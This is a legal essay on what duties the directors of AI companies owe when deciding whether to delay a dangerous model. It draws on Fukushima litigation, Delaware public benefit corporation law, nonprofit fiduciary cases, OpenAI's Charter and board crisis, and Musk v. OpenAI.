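Under the Tokyo High Court's approach, the directors would have no duty to wait. The court was not persuaded by an official assessment based on three earthquakes in 400 years, because none had happened in the relevant area. AI has no past catastrophes to count, and its experts disagree at least as much as the seismologists did. The court said a stricter standard would apply after Fukushima, but this means directors would owe a firm duty to halt only after the first disaster, which is a poor rule for a technology whose first disaster might be enormous.

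The District Court's approach would require more of the directors, though probably not a six-month halt. One internal estimate is weaker evidence than a national assessment. If a government institute and leading outside researchers backed the estimate, the directors would have to act in the meantime, for example by limiting the model to vetted customers, blocking its most dangerous uses or tightening security against theft. The argument for a full halt becomes strong only if the staff can show that none of these measures would work in time.

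Test results could also make a warning more credible than any earthquake forecast. A company can run a model in a controlled setting and see whether it helps a user design a pathogen, but TEPCO could not test its plant against a real tsunami. So further study is a better response for an AI company than it was for TEPCO, provided that the company holds the model back until it has the results, whereas TEPCO kept its reactors running during Muto's study.

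The effects of stopping also differ. Closing the Fukushima plants would have removed nearly a quarter of a region's power, whereas an AI company that postpones a model can keep selling its existing ones. But no competitor would have opened a less safe reactor on the same coast if TEPCO had closed its own, while an AI company's rivals might well release a similar model. A court that gave weight to the High Court's concern about harm to the public from a shutdown would have less reason to excuse an AI board on that ground, but the board could argue that its restraint would achieve little.

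None of these rulings binds a Delaware court, and Delaware's law is easier on directors. An exculpation clause would normally protect them from paying damages for carelessness, and proving a breach of the duty of oversight requires showing bad faith. Muto listened to his engineers, asked for an outside study and had his staff explain the plan to other power companies and to academics, who did not object. A Delaware judge would probably have dismissed the claim against him without deciding whether TEPCO should have closed the plant.

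## Public benefit corporations and the duty to balance

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may protect the public only if they believe stockholders will also benefit, a belief that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) do not need. Delaware has allowed companies to take this form since 2013, and nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs now trade on public markets or plan to, according to the law firm Weil. But courts have said very little about what duties PBC directors, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, owe.

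### What section 365 requires

To become a PBC, a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders. An AI company could therefore choose preventing AI disasters as its public benefit. Anthropic chose a broader benefit, which Lévesque quotes as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

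Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. It does not rank them. For catastrophic risks, the people whom the company affects are probably the most important addition to stockholders' interests. They include a stranger overseas who has never dealt with the company, and the board has to consider that stranger even if the charter's public benefit is unrelated, such as student loans.

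Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of outsiders affected by its conduct, but under section 365(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, they owe that duty to the corporation and its stockholders, not to the outsiders.

The same subsection contains a safe harbour for decisions that require balancing. It treats directors as having satisfied their fiduciary duties if the decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule written into statute. That seems right, since the last condition is almost the same as the ordinary test for waste.

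Section 365(c) protects directors further. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest for a director unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A founder whose shares gain value when the company releases a product can therefore usually vote for the release and still count as disinterested. If directors have no conflict, a court deciding whether an exculpation clause protects them does not treat their failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty, unless the charter provides otherwise. Even directors who never consider the public will therefore normally owe no damages for that failure.

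### Who can enforce the balance

Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Stockholders in ordinary Delaware companies need no minimum stake to bring a derivative suit, according to a casebook on H2O. In the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), the threshold for PBCs was worded only for derivative suits. It now covers every kind of lawsuit to enforce the balancing requirement.

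To sue to enforce the duty at a private company worth $500 billion, a plaintiff would need 2% of the shares, worth $10 billion. If the company were listed, $2 million of stock, or 0.0004%, would be enough. Going public makes the duty much easier to enforce, at least in principle. An advocacy group could afford $2 million of shares, but to bring a derivative suit it would have to own some before the decision it challenged and overcome the board's usual control over such suits.

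The people with standing often have the wrong incentives. In the earlier example of a $500 billion company, a six-month delay left the owners $7.5 billion worse off on balance, or 1.5% of the company's value, but saved society $100 billion. A fund with $1 billion invested in the company would lose $15 million by winning a lawsuit that forced the delay, though a fund with enough money in the rest of the economy might still come out ahead. A fund that sued to end a delay would not face this loss.

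A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. But the board chooses the standards for measuring this, and the company does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

The first written Delaware decision on PBC directors' duties in a change of control came on 29 July 2026. The facts below come from the stockholders' complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage.

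MPower Financing lends money to international students who want to study in the United States. Its own lenders required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise money by selling shares. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to help. They already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its stock, and Tilden Park had two representatives on the board.

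The funds first offered $15 million. On 30 January, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million but added a right to convert their debt into shares at $2.04 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Converting would give the funds nearly 85% of the company and cut the other stockholders' stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the terms the next day, with Tilden Park's representatives abstaining, but kept the right to look for a better deal. It then set up a committee of three disinterested directors, which hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser and told the adviser to seek a similar sum with much less dilution. Other investors had from 6 to 15 March to study the company's records and make offers. The stockholders complained that the adviser did not approach obvious candidates, such as the student lender Sallie Mae, and turned away a group of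 existing stockholders who offered $20 million.

MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers had recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half the shares wrote to ask for one. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a vote. By then the loan had grown to about $28 million and the conversion price had risen to $2.25. The funds also got the right to appoint a majority of the board.

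Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of MPower sued the committee for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for helping. If MPower had been an ordinary company, the committee would have had to seek the best price under *Revlon*. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), the judge ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because they cannot both pursue price alone and balance it against other interests.

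Cook then dismissed the case under the safe harbour. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. In their complaint, they challenged only the search for better terms, which concerned their own financial interests. They later argued in a brief that the committee had not balanced anything, but plaintiffs cannot add allegations in a brief. They had also never used their right to request the records that might have proved it. The deal was not waste either, because MPower got cash it badly needed.

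The claim against the funds failed too. Unlike an exculpation clause, the safe harbour protects people accused of helping directors breach their duties, because it means that no breach took place. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) identifies this wider protection as a distinctive feature of the PBC statute. The same protection could cover a large investor who pressed an AI company's board to release or withhold a model.

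Cook left open two questions about stricter review when control of a PBC changes hands. The first is whether courts should still apply a form of enhanced scrutiny, asking whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He suggested they might. The second is whether directors in such a deal count as informed if they merely avoid gross negligence, or only if their efforts to inform themselves were reasonable. Nothing in the opinion suggests that a court would look more closely at an ordinary product delay.

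A third uncertainty matters more for safety. Cook wrote that, under the stricter test, plaintiffs have to plead that directors failed to inform themselves about "the three interests" in section 365(a). Morrison Foerster (2026) thinks this reasoning could let directors defend themselves by showing that they considered any one of the three, though the firm advises boards to consider them all. If so, a board could study only revenue and still count as informed. That would be strange under a statute that requires balancing, and Cook did not need to adopt that reading, because the complaint before him dealt only with price. A plaintiff who alleged in detail that an AI company's directors never asked who might be hurt would have a much better argument than MPower's stockholders did.

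The most useful part of the decision for restraint is its rejection of a duty to get the best price. Unlike an ordinary company's board, a PBC's board can apparently sell to a lower bidder who promises more safety testing. Lawyers sometimes call this a "sweet pill" because it gives directors a reason to reject a rich bidder who does not share the company's mission. The Delaware Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the point, and Cook could have dismissed the case without deciding it.

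Cook never discusses whether the deal was good for MPower's students. The parties disputed the share price, and the directors won because price was no longer the only thing that counted under the law.

### Two boards with the same purpose

Suppose the imagined AI company facing a six-month delay is a PBC with the same stated purpose as Anthropic. The safety staff still estimate that waiting would save 90 lives on average, and the finance staff think it would cost $10 billion. That is about $111 million per life saved, or 11 times the $10 million used earlier.

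One board votes to wait, and its minutes record that it is doing so for the public's sake and that stockholders will probably be billions of dollars worse off. The directors do not trust anyone to estimate a new kind of risk to within a factor of ten, and they think that a company founded to develop AI responsibly should not risk strangers' lives. Those minutes could be evidence of bad faith in an ordinary company, but in a public benefit corporation they show the directors doing what the statute requires. The decision is informed and disinterested, and plenty of sensible people would approve of it, so the safe harbour applies. A stockholder who complained only about the lost revenue would make much the same mistake as MPower's stockholders.

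Another board reads the same reports and releases the model on schedule. Its members believe the company can influence safety standards only while it leads the field, and that a less careful rival would otherwise take its place. The charter refers to developing AI as well as doing so responsibly, so they can say they are serving the stated benefit too. Because they are also informed and disinterested, and plenty of sensible people would agree with their decision, the safe harbour protects them just as well.

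The law would protect the directors even if the sums clearly favored the other choice. In the example of the $500 billion company, waiting loses the owners $7.5 billion and saves everyone else nearly $100 billion. Waiting is therefore the better choice for any board that gives a dollar of harm to outsiders at least 8% of the weight of a dollar of harm to stockholders. A board that gives it 5% would release the model. Section 365 does not set the weight, and neither would a court. Directors who fear that a rival would cause the same disaster could justify release without giving outsiders a low weight. If losing the lead raised the chance of a rival's disaster by half a percentage point, that would cancel the delay's entire safety benefit.

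Public benefit corporation status does more to protect a board that holds back a dangerous technology than to restrain one that presses ahead. It gives cautious directors a defence they would have lacked in an ordinary company, as long as they were honest about their reasons, while directors who pressed ahead would probably have avoided liability anyway.

### Decisions the safe harbour would not cover

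A board that approves a release in ten minutes without reading the safety report would not be informed. This failure is wider in a public benefit corporation than in an ordinary company, because the directors have neglected to learn about the people the model might kill as well as the company's own exposure. Section 365(c) and the exculpation clause would probably still protect the directors from damages, but not from an order blocking the release.

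Directors face more legal risk when they have a personal stake in the decision. If a majority of them would each receive a $20 million bonus for shipping the model by December, they would not be disinterested. Section 365(c) would then no longer prevent a court from treating a failure to balance as disloyalty, so they could be liable for damages. The same would be true of directors who voted for a delay because they had invested in a competitor.

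Waste is harder to prove. Cook repeated the usual test, which requires that the company got "nothing whatsoever" for what it gave. A company that permanently deletes a finished model gets no money for it, and a stockholder might call that waste. But reducing negative effects is itself a public benefit under the statute, so the claim should fail if the directors had credible evidence of a grave danger. It might succeed if they deleted a $5 billion model on one director's hunch.

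A Delaware court would very probably refuse to apply the safe harbour to deliberate lawbreaking, even though the text does not mention good faith. Read literally, the safe harbour might seem to protect an informed and disinterested board that knowingly skips a test its published framework requires, contrary to California's SB 53, because it thinks the public will benefit from an earlier release. A court could refuse that protection either because nobody of sound judgment approves of knowingly breaking the law or because a board may not weigh obeying the law against other interests, but no court has had to choose between these grounds.

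Like the business judgment rule, the safe harbour applies only to decisions, so it would not help directors whose chief executive released the model without telling them.

### Does the board have to do anything?

Critics complain that the form allows directors to protect the public but does not require them to. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, objected in 2025 that the directors of the proposed PBC would have no duty to put the charity's mission above everything else. The objection describes section 365 correctly, since the section requires directors to balance the mission against profit but does not require them to put the mission first.

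The best reply is that PBC directors are obliged to balance. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many large companies' boards, writes that they "can and must" do so, and that choosing the form is "not a free pass". If no law covers a risk and the company would not suffer from it, an ordinary board may have no duty to ask how many strangers a model could kill. A PBC's board does have that duty, because those strangers are among the people the company affects. It cannot weigh their interests without finding out what the danger is, so it has to ask for the safety staff's estimate even if the finance staff regard the risk as negligible.

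The law firms that have commented on *Drakes Landing* also advise boards to record how they considered each of the three interests in their minutes, which stockholders can ask to inspect. A board that followed this advice and released a dangerous model would leave a record of what it knew about the danger and why it went ahead, which might make some directors think harder. The advice might equally lead lawyers to put the same standard paragraph about humanity in the minutes of every meeting, and a plaintiff would then have to prove that the balancing was a sham.

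A company can also make the duty to balance stricter through its charter. Under Section 365(c), a director's failure to balance does not count as disloyalty "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". Founders can therefore write a charter that treats this failure as disloyalty, and directors could then owe damages for it. The charter can also require annual public reports and certification by an outside body. It could probably forbid the release of certain models before specified tests, as an ordinary company's charter could.

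The attorneys general of Delaware and California wanted more from OpenAI than compliance with the statute. After long negotiations, the company committed to a structure that requires "primacy for safety and security", according to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, in Delaware News (2025).

The reply therefore refutes the claim that PBC status imposes no obligation, but it is a much weaker answer to people who want the law to make a board wait. Unless the charter sets stricter terms, directors must take the public's safety seriously when they decide, but they can still release the model.

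### Giving up the status

A Delaware PBC can become an ordinary company by amending its charter. The board has to propose the change, and a majority of the outstanding shares has to approve it. The people the PBC's mission is supposed to help have no vote. Until 2020 the law required approval by two-thirds of the shares, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The legislature also lowered the threshold for ordinary companies that wanted to become PBCs.

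xAI did abandon it, though under Nevada law. As Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, reported, Elon Musk set the company up in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. The Decoder quotes its purpose as to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". That sounds like a mission statement, but it closely follows the definition of general public benefit in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 78B*, which every benefit corporation in the state has to pursue. It contains nothing specific to AI.

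On paper, Nevada's law is stricter than Delaware's in several ways.

| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Vote needed to drop the status | A majority of the outstanding shares | Two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally cannot vote |
| Reports | To stockholders, at least every two years | To shareholders and on the company's website, every year |
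| Who can sue over the public benefit | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million of a listed company's shares | The company, holders of 2% of a class of shares, any director, holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else the charter or bylaws authorise |
| Priority for the mission | The board must balance | The board need not put any interest first, unless the company has declared that a specific benefit has priority |

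Any director's right to sue could matter a great deal in a dispute over safety, because a director who lost a vote on a dangerous release would know the facts and would not need to own shares. A Nevada company could also authorise a safety organisation to sue. But directors do not have to pay damages when the company fails to produce a public benefit, and the annual assessment of the company's compliance is less strict than The Decoder reports. The statute requires the company to use a standard developed by an independent body, but the company can do the assessment itself, without an outside audit, whereas The Decoder reports that an outsider must do it.

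xAI did not remain a public benefit corporation (PBC) for long. It dropped the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report based on state records. This was about a year after Musk started the company, and he was in litigation with OpenAI at the time. If xAI followed the statute, the holders of at least two-thirds of every class of its shares approved the change. The change attracted so little notice that Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies with PBC status a year later.

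In May 2026 Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and become part of SpaceX, according to Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*. SpaceX's board is therefore responsible for decisions about Grok, under Texas law. A benefit corporation's mission lasts only as long as enough of its shareholders want to keep it, unless someone other than the investors can veto a change to it.

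## Nonprofit boards and loyalty to a charitable purpose

A nonprofit has no shareholders who could vote to abandon its mission, as xAI's shareholders did. Its directors must use its money and powers for the purpose stated in its founding documents, whereas an ordinary corporate board must pursue stockholder wealth. A charity's board can therefore delay a dangerous product if it believes the delay serves the charity's purpose, even if it doesn't believe anyone will profit from waiting.

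### What changes when nobody owns the organisation

A nonprofit can make a profit but cannot distribute it to its members, directors or officers. It can pay people reasonably for their work, but must spend whatever is left on its purpose or save it for later.

In the earlier example, holding a model back for six months cost a company $10 billion, and the loss fell on the people its directors served. A charity that lost $10 billion would lose only a means of pursuing its purpose, so its board should weigh the loss by the good the charity would have done with the money.

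Charity directors owe duties of care and loyalty, which courts mostly borrow from company law. *Courts, Constituencies, and the Enforcement of Fiduciary Duties in the Nonprofit Sector* questions this borrowing, because nonprofits get their income from different sources and answer to different groups. *The Principal Problem*, a note in the Virginia Law Review, raises the more basic problem that nobody has settled whether nonprofit directors owe their duties to the organisation, its donors, the people it helps or someone else.

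A charity's beneficiaries can rarely sue, so the state attorney general sues for them. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a family foundation, Delaware's attorney general complained that this left beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court replied that the law plainly gives him the job, and that if he does not challenge a deal in which directors have a personal interest, he has in effect ratified it for the beneficiaries.

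### Committees that never met

The usual starting point for the standard of care is a case about Sibley Memorial Hospital in Washington, D.C., brought by a group of patients. The hospital's 1960 by-laws created a finance committee and an investment committee, but neither met until 1971. Meanwhile, the treasurer kept much of the hospital's money in bank accounts, including a checking account that paid no interest. That account usually held more than $250,000 and once held nearly $1 million. Several trustees had positions at the banks that benefited.

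In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries* (1974), Judge Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia preferred to hold charity directors to the standard for company directors rather than the one for trustees of traditional trusts, because the directors of a large charity do much the same work as company directors. A company director is often liable only for gross negligence and can delegate investment decisions if he keeps supervising, while a trustee is liable for simple negligence and cannot delegate those decisions. But Gesell also wrote that charity directors must use "ordinary and reasonable care", which sounds stricter than avoiding gross negligence, and he did not really reconcile the two.

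The trustees still lost, because they had let the treasurer do as he liked for a decade and had ignored the relevant parts of the yearly audits. Gesell held that directors may rely on an expert's judgement to interpret reports, but not as an excuse for ignoring them. He found no conspiracy with the banks, and he neither removed the trustees nor made them pay damages. He ordered the hospital to adopt a written investment policy and disclose its dealings with trustees' banks, and he required every new trustee to read his opinion.

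A nonprofit AI developer whose safety committee never met would be in much the same position as Sibley, with far more at stake. If *Stern* is a guide, a court that found the problem early would order the committee to start meeting but would not tell it what to decide.

### A "palpable and identifiable threat"

*Oberly v. Kirby* is the leading Delaware case on charity directors' duties. The F.M. Kirby Foundation held about 80% of its assets in one company, Alleghany, and tax law required it to sell most of the stake. In 1985 the foundation swapped the shares for American Express stock that Alleghany owned. Fred Kirby ran both the foundation and Alleghany, and all four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany shares. The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which prohibits almost all such self-dealing.

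The court applied company law and upheld the swap as fair, since the foundation got the market price and would probably have got less elsewhere. It said that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's facially valid decisions any more than a business's. But it said that people who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals breaches the certificate of incorporation and is beyond the charity's powers.

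The first of these statements would protect a board that delayed a model to serve the charity's purpose, and would often protect a board that released it. The second is probably the closest Delaware law comes to forbidding a charity from endangering its mission.

The threshold seems high. Fred Kirby had served as the foundation's only member for eleven years, although its certificate required at least three. He then secretly made his wife and children members, and together they removed his siblings from the board. The court disapproved of some of this but saw no threat to the foundation, whose assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under him. The court had no reason to consider an action that would probably do good but had a small chance of doing terrible harm.

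### Selling a hospital to start something else

In January 1999 the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, founded in 1869 and among the best of its kind, received budget forecasts that it would lose $3.4 million to $6.4 million that year. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre, had offered to buy its buildings. About five weeks later the board voted to sell for as close as possible to $45 million, although an appraiser had valued the property at $46 million to $55 million. The board planned to close the hospital and open clinics in poorly served parts of the city.

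The board's adviser stood to earn 1% of the value of any deal. He thought the hospital had no value as a business but its land was worth a great deal. When another hospital group offered to keep the hospital open and guaranteed to cover its losses for five years, he did not tell the board about the guarantee.

New York law required a court to approve the sale, and the attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, opposed it. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), Judge Fried of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, refused permission. He did not find that the terms were fair or that the sale would promote the hospital's purposes. He wrote that directors of a charity owe a "duty of obedience", which requires them to be faithful to its purposes and goals. Sloan Kettering wanted the building for breast cancer patients, a use he called extremely worthwhile but irrelevant.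 LexPlug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a case summary for law students, interprets the rule as allowing a board to sell a charity's assets to pay for a new mission only as a last resort.

By the same reasoning, a charity founded to make AI safe could not easily close its laboratory and fund malaria nets, even if the nets did more good. Pausing to make its own models safer would not raise this problem, because the charity would still be pursuing its original purpose.

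### Is obedience a separate duty?

Fried treated obedience as a separate duty, but many lawyers do not. *Unruly Boards* (Faul and Kumaran, 2026) calls the duty impractical and largely redundant, and proposes keeping obedience only as a principle behind the other duties. The law professor Linda Sugin has argued for keeping the duty. The State Bar of Michigan finds it unclear whether the duty to follow a charity's articles belongs to good faith, loyalty or the ban on self-dealing, and notes that courts seldom mention obedience.

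The dispute matters most when directors are careful and unselfish but wrong about what their organisation is for. Directors who study the options and then spend an AI safety charity's money on a museum have been neither careless nor self-serving. Either a separate duty of obedience or a duty of loyalty to the charity's purpose would cover this. *Oberly* reaches the same result without using the word "obedience", by treating acts that seriously threaten the purpose as beyond the charity's powers. So Faul and Kumaran seem right that the label rarely changes the result, as long as courts read loyalty broadly enough.

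How narrowly the founders wrote the purpose probably matters more, because a narrow purpose is much easier to violate than an instruction to benefit everyone. The Manhattan hospital's certificate, for example, named the parts of the body it was to treat, so a judge could tell when the board had strayed.

### OpenAI's purpose and its Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The mission appears in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles it published in 2018. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote most of the Charter, according to Time.

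The Charter is not legally a corporate charter. Under *Oberly*, an action that clearly threatened the purpose in the certificate would exceed the nonprofit's powers. Breaking a promise in the Charter would not automatically exceed those powers, though a court might treat the Charter as evidence of what the purpose means. The board could also rewrite the Charter without the formalities of amending the certificate.

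OpenAI declared in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. No court would read this as giving every person the right to sue. But the declaration still has some legal meaning, because *Oberly* puts a charity's beneficiaries in the same position as a company's stockholders, with the attorney general representing them. On that reading, OpenAI's nonprofit directors owe humanity roughly the same duty that Ford's directors owed the Dodge brothers as stockholders.

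The Charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

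Few companies have made a promise like OpenAI's to stop competing with a rival and start helping it, but OpenAI left itself to judge whether the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously, is close to building AGI and is ahead. A board could honestly answer no to any of these for years. OpenAI also made the promise to the world rather than to a particular company, so a rival would struggle to enforce it as a contract. The attorney general could cite the promise, but would have to argue that OpenAI's refusal to help the rival defeated its charitable purpose as well as broke its word. Even a willing board would have to make sure that an agreement to stop competing complied with competition law.

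### Does the purpose require restraint?

These commitments suggest an argument that OpenAI's nonprofit board, or any board with a similar purpose, must sometimes hold a model back. A board fails in its duty by going ahead if the purpose binds its directors, going ahead would threaten that purpose, and waiting would protect it better than any alternative.

*Oberly* and the Manhattan hospital case both support the view that the purpose binds the directors, and OpenAI has accepted this in its dealings with investors. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says the company told investors that its duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one. Investors who accepted those terms could not easily complain about a delay.

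It is harder to show that going ahead threatens the purpose. OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to benefit people, and an unreleased model benefits almost nobody. Delaying the imagined model's release by six months would save 90 lives on average. But if the model would itself prevent more than 180 deaths a year, for example through better diagnoses, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevents. A charity for all of humanity has to count both the people the delay would save and the people who would die because of it.

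If the imagined disaster would cause extinction, killing all 8 billion people instead of 100,000, the same delay would save 7.2 million lives on average, even without counting future generations. To outweigh that, the model would have to prevent 14.4 million deaths a year, about a quarter of all deaths worldwide. So the argument for restraint is weak for moderate disasters but very strong for the worst ones, provided the board believes the estimate. It is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "palpable and identifiable". A repeatable test result would be more likely to meet that standard than a forecast on which experts disagree.

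OpenAI usually argues that waiting would not protect its charitable purpose, because falling behind would defeat it. In its Charter, OpenAI committed to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" so that it could influence how AGI affects society. Its lawyers told the attorney general that richer companies with no commitment to safe and beneficial AI would overtake it unless it raised more capital. This argument could be true, even though the lawyers were defending a plan to raise money and nearly any AI company could say the same about its competitors.

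The reply depends on numbers that a board could at least try to estimate. The delay in the example removes a risk of 9 in 10,000. Suppose a careless rival's model would carry a risk of 3 in 1,000, and waiting makes the rival 30 percentage points more likely to release it. The added risk is 30% of 3 in 1,000, or 9 in 10,000, which exactly cancels the benefit. If the rival would release its model regardless, the delay adds little risk and the reply mostly fails.

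The reply also depends on who the rival is. OpenAI said in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. Losing the lead to a careful competitor therefore does not defeat that purpose. If it did, OpenAI's promise to assist such a competitor would make no sense. A board that relies on the reply should have to explain why the company most likely to overtake its own is more dangerous.

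Finally, a delay may not be the best way to serve the charitable purpose. The board could release the model only to vetted customers, remove its most dangerous abilities or share its safety methods with rivals. In the Manhattan hospital case, the judge faulted the directors for barely considering offers that would have kept the hospital open. A nonprofit board that considered only full release or a complete halt could face similar criticism, whichever it chose.

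Money also matters to the nonprofit as a means to its charitable purpose. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of OpenAI's commercial company, so if a delay cost that company $10 billion, the nonprofit's share of the loss would be around $2.5 billion, or about $28 million for each of the 90 lives. If the nonprofit could save lives for less than that, say by funding defences against AI-designed diseases, it would do more good by releasing the model. In the extinction example, however, the same $2.5 billion is about $350 a life, and hardly any charity can save lives for that little.

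A purpose like OpenAI's can require restraint, but only when the directors themselves conclude that the danger is very large, that waiting would reduce it and that no lesser measure would be enough. Directors who reached that conclusion and released the model anyway to make money would be disloyal. If they honestly reached a different conclusion after a proper inquiry, *Oberly* suggests that a court would not intervene. Even then, nonprofit directors may not reason, as an ordinary board could, that a danger to the public is acceptable because the owners would profit.

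### The firing of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. In a short statement, they said, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work.

The board had the legal authority to carry out the firing. Time notes that the decision put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk, but that board members had no fiduciary duty to increase shareholders' profits. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but held no seat on the board, and no investor could vote the directors out.

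The decision lasted five days. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for Altman's return. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the firing. Altman got his job back, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to remain.

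The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's firing, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

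Toner gave a different emphasis that May, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. The two accounts can be reconciled. The directors may not have objected to any particular model, but a board can't judge whether the next release is safe if it can't trust what its chief executive says. Without the full report or the board's records, outsiders cannot tell how much this concern mattered to each director.

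The hurried process resembles the one in *Van Gorkom*, but the comparison is not quite fair because the directors knew Altman well and had worked with him for some time, whereas Trans Union's board knew almost nothing about the price it approved. Some critics also argue that the firing damaged the mission it was meant to protect.

The reversal showed that legal authority has little effect without people willing to act on it. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not make researchers stay, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for both computers and money. Critics have pointed to the employees' financial stakes as a motive for siding with Altman, while OpenAI's lawyers call that suggestion outrageous and say the employees believed in the mission. A group of 700 could have included people with either motive or both.

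No court ordered OpenAI's directors to reinstate Altman, and they did not necessarily breach their duties by doing so. If nearly all the employees had left for Microsoft, as they threatened to, the nonprofit would have controlled a laboratory with almost no staff while the same people built the same models at a company with no charitable purpose. Once that threat was credible, taking Altman back may have been the better way to serve the nonprofit's mission.

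A board that ordered a long delay could face similar pressure, since the delay might also reduce the value of employees' shares and competitors would be glad to hire those employees. The board would have a better chance of withstanding this pressure if it had evidence it could show staff and had won over some senior researchers before announcing the decision.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued as a donor in 2024 to enforce its charitable purpose. While the case was pending, California's attorney general refused him relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf.

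Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. He argued that he had given the money for a charitable purpose and that Altman and Brockman had turned the charity into a business for their own benefit. He also claimed unjust enrichment and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. According to Gold and Delouya in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, he wanted the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the 2025 restructuring.

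OpenAI answered that the nonprofit was still in charge and that Musk himself had once pushed for a for-profit arm. Its lawyers also argued that his donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm. One of them, John Coates of Harvard, said it had generated around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

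The jury in Oakland did not decide any of these issues because it found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his charitable trust claim, and he sued in federal court in August 2024. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. The nine jurors returned their verdict on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

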